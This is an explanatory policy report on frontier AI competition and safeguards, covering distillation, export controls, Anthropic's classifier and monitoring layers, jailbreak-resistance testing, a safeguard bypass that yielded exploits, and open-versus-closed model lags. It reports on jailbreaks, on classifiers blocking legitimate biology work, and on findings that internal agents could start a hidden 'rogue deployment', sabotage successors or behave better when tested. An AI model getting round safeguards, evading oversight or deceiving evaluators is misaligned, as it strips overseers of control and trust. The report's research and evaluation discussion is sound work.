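Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier through talent, loopholes in the chip controls, and distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. If so, their progress is poor evidence that export controls have failed. Distillation needs chips, both to process the answers and to train the new model, so Anthropic sees measures against it as a complement to export controls.

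The accusers have an interest in this conclusion. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported strict export controls. SCSP, which is also worried about distillation, cautions that nobody has independently verified the accusers' counts. It also finds that nobody can tell from benchmark results what Chinese engineers achieved themselves and what they copied.

The government's list also has problems. The three agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But several of those models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. These later models may have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but not to the original R1, which startled American investors when it was released in January 2025. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that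 OpenAI lets anyone download.

The quantities also suggest a limited role. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude produced 2,000 tokens, the total was 300 million, or about a hundred-thousandth of the data used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At that rate, even Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have produced only about 300 billion. These amounts can't replace pretraining, although they could be very useful in post-training, where developers need far less data and care more about its quality. A rival also can't learn from a model's answers how to build an efficient mixture of experts or keep a huge training run stable, problems for which DeepSeek published its own solutions.

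The timing counts against the strongest version of the claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese progress. On the index that SCSP uses, Chinese models came closest to American ones in January 2025, before nearly all of the exchanges that Anthropic has counted. DeepSeek may have been distilling other companies' models by then, but if the claim were right, the gap should have kept shrinking as the distillation campaigns grew, and it widened during the rest of 2025.

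The best evidence that distillation matters is a report that better safeguards against it helped delay GLM-5.5, Z.AI's next flagship model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes this claim to a person familiar with the company. Z.AI had planned to release the model in November and then hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could now push it into 2027. In the meantime, the company released an improved model built on an older one, so the safeguards hadn't stopped its progress.

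Distillation has therefore probably saved Chinese developers months of post-training work and a good deal of money, though most of the engineering was their own. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the companies' new defences against distillation or the November chip rule was responsible, because the two arrived within weeks of each other.

### Have copyright and privacy law slowed frontier training?

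Copyright law could restrict far more data than any of these measures, since most books, articles and computer code belong to someone, but in practice it has mainly cost developers money. In 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The company then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. That is more than the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates it costs to build a leading system. But Anthropic had to destroy only the pirated files, not its models, and it went on training new models.

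Privacy law has caused some delays, mostly to products in Europe. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, and in 2024 Meta postponed training on European users' public posts until 2025. Neither delay stopped developers from training frontier models elsewhere on other data.

There is little sign that either body of law has slowed frontier training as a whole. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026 than in the years before, which would be surprising if a shortage of lawful text were holding the company back. Progress might have been even faster without the lawsuits, but developers could compensate with, for example, licences, synthetic text and better filtering of the data they already have.

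Courts could still change this by ordering a company to destroy a model or by requiring a licence for every work. The largest developers could afford many of those licences, while universities and small companies could not, and developers in countries with looser rules would gain an advantage. Copyright also makes a poor safety rule because it protects ownership regardless of how dangerous the content is. A developer could be sued for training on a pirated cookbook but may freely train on an openly licensed paper about making a virus more transmissible.

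## Safeguards at deployment

Rules on compute, algorithms and data mostly apply before a developer has a finished model, while deployment safeguards apply afterwards. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is a useful example because it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is meant for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

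### The layers of protection

Developers start by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, such as one to write ransomware. Refusals cost little to run and stop many people who ask directly. They can fail when someone disguises a request's purpose, and the model can also refuse honest users, such as a nurse who asks what dose of a drug is lethal in order to avoid it.

Classifiers add a separate check. They are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers during a conversation and stop the main model from replying if something looks dangerous. A user who talks the main model into helping still has to get past them. The hard part is deciding what to block, because people who defend computers and people who attack them do many of the same things. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. (An exploit, in the table, is a program that uses a software flaw to break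 into a system.)

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
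| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, investigating an attack | Allow |

Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker Claude model answers instead and the user sees a notice. In Anthropic's early data at launch, more than 95 per cent of sessions had no fallback.

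That average hides large differences between users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. An update in August cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85 per cent. This mainly helped people with everyday questions about health or schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for their research.

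Even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million requests are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It stops 99 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, or roughly a thousand harmless ones for each dangerous one. Whether that is acceptable depends on the severity of the harm, so it may be justified for requests about pathogens but not for requests about minor website break-ins.

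Honest users can at least work around a block they can see. Fable 5 at first also had hidden safeguards against helping people develop frontier language models. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic apologised, told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible, and warned that users might see more false positives. Hidden safeguards are harder for an attacker to study, but honest researchers can't tell whether a bad answer comes from the model or from a restriction.

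Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. It can catch someone who divides an attack into harmless-looking steps, and the company can then close the account. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days for this purpose, including traffic from business customers, which is a drawback for a hospital or law firm with confidential files. Monitoring also tends to detect misuse after the model has answered, and a determined group can open more accounts, as distillers have allegedly done.

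Identity checks are useful because the same request may be fine from one person and dangerous from another, a problem classifiers can't solve. For example, a bank's security team may need to write an exploit to test the bank's own systems. Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders, and now has a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards. Such programmes suit large institutions better than independent researchers, students or a small clinic in a country the company knows little about. They also give criminals and spies a reason to steal a trusted user's account.

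In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a few users before everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, credits that model with finding more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in systems thought to be highly secure. Defenders had about two months to repair flaws using a model of this kind before Fable 5 came out with safeguards, but companies outside the programme had to wait for help that their competitors already had.

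The last resort is to withdraw access, either from one user or from everybody. This stops further use of a closed model almost immediately, even if the other safeguards have failed. But withdrawing access from everybody cuts off honest customers too, and criminals keep anything they have already obtained from the model.

### How much effort the safeguards withstand

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets round a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks work for only a single request, while a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful requests. Testers usually measure the strength of safeguards by how much skilled effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

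*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's classifiers. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content, used a language model to generate examples of both, and trained the classifiers on them. In a test with 10,000 artificial attacks, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, though running the model took 23.7 per cent more compute.

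Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early, strict version of Anthropic's safeguard against jailbreaks without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic let the public attack a more usable version for a week in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak. The next version, from January 2026, refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and needed much less compute.

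These low refusal rates came from classifiers that covered a narrow set of questions about weapons. Anthropic blocked nearly all of biology in Fable 5 because it was no longer sure that a narrow set was enough for a model that can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. Better classifiers block fewer honest users, but more capable models make more kinds of question dangerous, which leads to more honest users being blocked again.

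The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two models released six months apart in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for an amateur but a minor one for a government weapons programme. A jailbreak found by one expert can also spread to people who couldn't have found it themselves.

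Fable 5's results were better. Outside researchers competing for a reward spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. By the end of June, Anthropic still knew of none. The 1,000 hours and AISI's seven hours aren't directly comparable, because the outside researchers may be less skilled than AISI's team. But the two figures do suggest that a developer can make misuse slow enough for monitoring to have a chance of catching it. Anthropic thinks making a model fully resistant is probably impossible.

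The number of jailbreaks is a poor measure of danger, so Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools scores 0, whatever its other ratings.

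Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, a safeguard loses value as publicly available tools improve, even if nobody ever breaks the safeguard.

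### Why open-weight models set the limit

Most of these layers run on the developer's own servers, so they don't protect a model whose weights anyone can download. Only the trained refusals are included in the download, and they are cheap to remove, as they were from Llama 2 Chat. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data protects open-weight models for longer, but mainly against misuse that requires specialised knowledge.

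Some open models are easy to misuse even without changes to the weights. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, compared DeepSeek's R1-0528 with American models. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The testers used only prompts, so the gap reflects how much work each developer had put into safety. Better safety training could close the gap for ordinary users, but someone willing to fine-tune the weights could undo that training.

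A test from June 2026 is more relevant to the newest models because it checked whether other models could produce the same output. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained a list of software vulnerabilities, with a working exploit for one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, whose K2 models have open weights, both found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same exploit. For that task, Fable 5's safeguards protected nobody even when they worked, because the same output was available from other models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders can easily check it.

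Safeguards on a closed model therefore protect against misuse of a given ability only until an open model has it too. If that takes eight months, a safeguard that stops 99 per cent of attempts allows a tenth as much misuse in that time as one that stops 90 per cent, but neither extends that period. How far open models lag is as important as how strong the safeguards are.

A weaker open model may be enough for an attacker. Goemans and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A criminal who would have to spend weeks jailbreaking a closed model may prefer to run a weaker open one for longer. Stronger safeguards on closed models make that choice more attractive, so some of the misuse they prevent will move to open models.

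The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were using cheap open models.

Closed models can also be used by people the developer hasn't identified, because a company can check its direct customer's identity and still not know who is using the model if that customer resells access. Developers can reduce this problem by checking resellers more carefully and closing accounts faster, but they can't do this for open models that others have released. Against attackers who use those open models, ordinary security work such as installing updates seems a better use of money than adding another safeguard to a closed model.

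### Government control of access

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its weaker models available.

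A US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls it "unprecedented". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes it as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Chip controls had covered only the hardware that runs a model, whereas this order treated a model's answer as an export, even if the person reading it was in California.

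The order came after the government discovered the Amazon report. Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written explanation. Over the next two weeks it worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. That figure doesn't measure how the model will fare against new techniques. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

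On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review of national security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

The government had some reason to act before it had all the facts. A serious jailbreak in a model with Mythos's abilities could do a lot of damage in two weeks, and because the model was closed, the government could reverse its decision with little lasting harm. But if Anthropic's tests are right, foreigners could get what the order blocked from Kimi K2.7 the whole time. The order also left cyber defenders without Mythos 5 for two weeks. The fix, a new classifier, still disrupts honest users' routine coding and debugging by flagging more harmless requests.

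Restricting access by nationality is especially difficult for software. Greenberg Traurig warns that businesses build models into sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, and that an employee may use a restricted model without knowing it. To comply, a company would have to find everywhere it uses such a model and identify which staff and contractors are foreign nationals. A rule that limited particular abilities to verified users would address the danger better, because nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model.

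Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and compute for testing. These are voluntary commitments from one company. Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a transparent process for government decisions on releases. This would be better than orders whose criteria are not public.

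Officials who control access to a model may also want to use it themselves. Goldstein cites a report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. A government that uses a model for attacks has reason to keep it from rivals and to want its own version unrestricted. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make it easier to tell whether a restriction served public safety or some other purpose.

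### Models used inside the company

These safeguards do little about a model that its developer uses before release. Employees may use versions with fewer restrictions. AI agents may also write code or run experiments with access to the company's own systems, and a misaligned agent could use that access to act against its developer.

METR studied this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge. This finding doesn't show that any agents had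 done so.

Testing the finished model just before release comes too late for such risks. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, argues that a misaligned model could sabotage its successor long before the public sees either. The risk also depends on the company, for example on whether its monitoring covers every agent and what staff do after an alarm. And a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in normal use.

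Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. This lets them check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and point out what it has missed. A company can share information with them that it couldn't publish, such as details of its training methods.

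Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had started work on these terms. The company had committed to stronger outside assessment in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also notes that the company had signed a White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

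METR's first results show how much a company can still withhold from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could also disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists but have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

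The reason for the redactions is fair, since a public report on how to speed up AI research would help everyone do so. A regulator with proper security could read the full version. Until one does, the value of these reports depends heavily on the evaluators' independence and skill.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms of agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour. They will also examine whether models have tried it during internal use and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

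OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from rumours, but it weakens one of the main advantages of working on site, which is hearing about problems that no document records.

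Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Goodfire's work, which analyses what happens inside models, seems to him much like a contract job for OpenAI because its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. The work may still make models safer, but it shouldn't count as outside scrutiny.

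Conflicts of interest are another difficulty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. An evaluator with that much at stake may hesitate to publish findings that damage its partner. Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess, and acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund this work, what evaluators should see or how they should report it. A levy on frontier developers, paid out by a public body that also chose the evaluators, would remove much of the conflict.

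Evaluators also need some influence over how developers respond to their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have poor access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about frontier development. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. For example, an evaluator could disprove a claim that monitoring covers every internal agent. A law could go further and forbid the developer to keep using the model internally until it had fixed the problem.

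## How far ahead the leading developers are

How much deployment safeguards and export controls achieve depends on the lead, the time a follower needs to match what the leader can already do. Estimates from 2026 range from a few weeks to nine months, partly because people use "lead" to mean different gaps and partly because they measure the same gap differently.

### Four leads that are often confused

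The shortest lead is that of one company over the next. In late April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the highest of any generally available model, against 156.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 156.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so OpenAI was two or three months ahead. That estimate is uncertain because the margin of error on each score was larger than the difference between them. Globaia, which charts the index, counts 12 changes of leader since March 2023, or about one every three or four months.

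The American lead over Chinese developers, measured between the best models from each country, matters most for judging export controls. The lead of closed models over open-weight ones determines how long deployment safeguards remain useful. Epoch AI points out that these two gaps look similar because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, while the best American models are closed. The gaps could quickly diverge if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, because open models would then fall further behind even if Chinese models did not.

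Large models also have a lead over anything that runs on a consumer machine. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers more often tune small models to particular benchmarks. The largest open models are far too big for such a card. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the card's memory. Anyone who wants to run Kimi K3 will therefore usually have to rent chips from a cloud company, which a government can regulate, whereas nobody supervises what people run on a gaming computer.

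### Turning test scores into months

The usual measure of a lag is the time between the leader reaching a score and a follower reaching it. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, on 7 August 2025. Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, on 20 April 2026, giving a lag of 256 days, or 8.4 months. Z.AI's GLM-5.1 had come within 0.1 points of GPT-5 on 7 April, so a shortfall far smaller than the margin of error added 13 days to the measured lag.

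Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models at only four months, because it measures the lag differently. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it takes the best open model so far and looks for the last date when the best closed model was no better. No closed model beat Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so by this method Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind on its release day. To allow for measurement error, Epoch AI also recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as level if it wins in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If it required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

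The 8.4-month figure is more useful for judging safeguards, because it measures how long GPT-5's overall level of ability was available only in closed models. Epoch AI's method is better for tracking how far the best open model lags on a given day. Epoch AI also measures the gap in points, which averaged 8, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, so the four-month estimate is at the low end of what the same data support.

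CAISI uses a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and assumes that the probability of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))),

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties together puts every model on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a similar scale for models that had never taken the same tests. Researchers need something like this because most benchmarks saturate within months or years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer rank them.

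### Lags of two to eight months for the same model

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the model's hacking ability with 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* instead compares models on a public index from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI.

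| Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI reads them | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | None given (worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
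| CAISI, all five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's as a measure of general ability. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and DeepSeek could not have trained on two of them because they were not public. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5, then the best American model it had tested, scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of error of about 28 points. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

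In a comparison covering 2023 to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. This comparison counts scores within one point as equal, a stricter margin than the one used in the four-month estimate for open models. The two averages also cover different periods, so they don't show that open models are three months ahead of Chinese ones, and most of the best open models are themselves Chinese.

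In September 2026, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Using data up to 1 September, Mozilla fitted a trend to METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete, judged by how long the tasks take people. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. But the measurements were METR's, and the result is close to Epoch AI's.

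The figure of nine months, from late November, is a warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which gives "up to nine months" as a possible gap and attributes the risk to export controls, distillation defences and the state of Chinese chips. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports delays to the flagship models of DeepSeek and Z.AI. The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. These reports are reasons to expect a wider gap, but none of them includes a new test of the models.

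### Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 was the strongest sign that the American lead might be disappearing. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. According to scaling01, it came third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind those two models. Some experts had put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that it had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which had also just released a model.

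A government assessment published on 23 July was less favourable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on two kinds of hacking task. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each. K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the previous best open model at hacking, GLM-5.2, which scored 24 per cent. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any program on the target. The best models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

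The other task was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished six and seven out of ten. The network had no defenders and was built with a route for the attacker, so a real company with good security would be harder to break into. Even so, K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a way in.

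The two institutes did not convert these scores into months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire estimated from the assessment that China is about six months behind in hacking ability, and put it six to eight months behind overall. The test supports only the hacking estimate, because it covered nothing else. K3 could be close to the frontier in ordinary programming and half a year behind in writing exploits. K3's overall cyber score is also less certain than other models' scores because it came from ExploitBench alone.

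The evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For a criminal, the gap between K3 and the public version of an American model is therefore smaller than the gap in scores, and K3 may be more useful for some attacks.

A lag also doesn't show how much of a developer's ability it built itself. McGuire relays the White House's claim that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that policymakers should distinguish "homegrown" ability from ability that depends on American chips, models and staff, because only the dependent kind would shrink if the United States cut off access.

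### Why the estimates disagree

Saturated tests make the lag look shorter. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GPT-5.5 scored 99 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 96 per cent. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, the scores were 78 and 44. V4 Pro was therefore 3 per cent or 44 per cent behind, depending on the test, which makes percentage gaps hard to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the American lead at 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. Converting either figure into months requires knowing how fast scores on the underlying tests rise. Very hard tests can make the lag look longer. K3 scored zero out of 41 for the most serious exploits, and would have scored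 the same whether it was one month or one year from its first success.

Tuning to public tests also shortens the apparent lag. A developer can train a model on similar questions, or keep adjusting it until its scores improve, without making it much better at other work. Closed developers do this too, but Epoch AI cites evidence that open models' scores drop more on private tests, and accepts that its own estimate may therefore be too low. The choice of subjects can lengthen or shorten the measured lag. V4 Pro narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of scientific reasoning but scored 32 per cent on hacking, compared with 46 per cent for Opus. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight, so a user who cares only about science would find V4 Pro much less than eight months behind.

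The gap between American and Chinese developers' internal models is probably wider than the gap between their public ones. Public comparisons date an ability from a model's release, but the developer may have used the model internally for months. OpenAI, for example, already has a model beyond GPT-6.2. Chinese developers also hold back unfinished models, which partly cancels the error, but an American company with a dangerous model has more reason to delay its release or restrict it to a few partners.

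The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures each open model at release, when its lag is smallest. A developer that is two months behind on release day and publishes nothing for the next six months will then be eight months behind. Epoch AI's daily average includes the time between releases.

Other testing choices make the lag look longer than it is for some users. UK AISI made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, and thinks its results slightly understate their abilities. Most tests also ignore price. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 on hacking tasks that both solved every time, so an attacker could run V4 Pro about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. Extra attempts help when a model succeeds occasionally, as K3 did against the simulated network, but not when it is incapable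 of the task.

For general ability, the errors that make the lag look shorter seem larger than those that make it look longer. Four months is therefore better treated as a low estimate for open models. CAISI's estimate of eight months is more credible because it used private tests. A defender worried about cheap, repeated attacks should plan for less than eight months.

### Has the gap narrowed?

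The best evidence of a trend comes from evaluators who repeated the same method.

| Measure | Earlier lag of open models | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, average | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI) | 4 months (January to May 2026, Epoch AI) |
| UK AISI, hacking | 6 to 10 months (models from January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (models from April and June 2026) |
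| Artificial Analysis index, at release | 9.8 months (DeepSeek-V3, December 2024) | 3.4 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |

The large fall in the last row starts from the widest gap on record, which exaggerates the trend. Epoch AI's earlier figure is an average over almost three years, including periods when open models were close behind, and its increase of one month is small compared with the uncertainty. The narrowing in hacking ability is more convincing, because UK AISI ran the tests itself and found that the gap had narrowed with two different open models. But it compared only a few models, and the lag was longer on the simulated networks than on the short tasks.

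The lag in months can stay the same while the difference in ability grows. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models of February on UK AISI's short tasks. Between those months, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever seen. A four-month lag is measured the same way whether or not it includes such a jump, but if it does, defenders will face a much more capable model when open developers catch up. UK AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open developers will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

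None of the measurements of the lead in months covers GPT-6 or later models, so a test of the newest open and closed models could produce quite a different result.

### Price and adoption

The model people use may not be the most capable one. Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's finding that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed one on Artificial Analysis's index, at 60 per cent of the price. A customer using a model to sort documents or answer routine questions may never notice the difference in ability.

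Open models aren't always cheaper. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found that V4 Pro cost from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more, depending on the benchmark. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens for Kimi K3, more than some versions of the American flagships cost.

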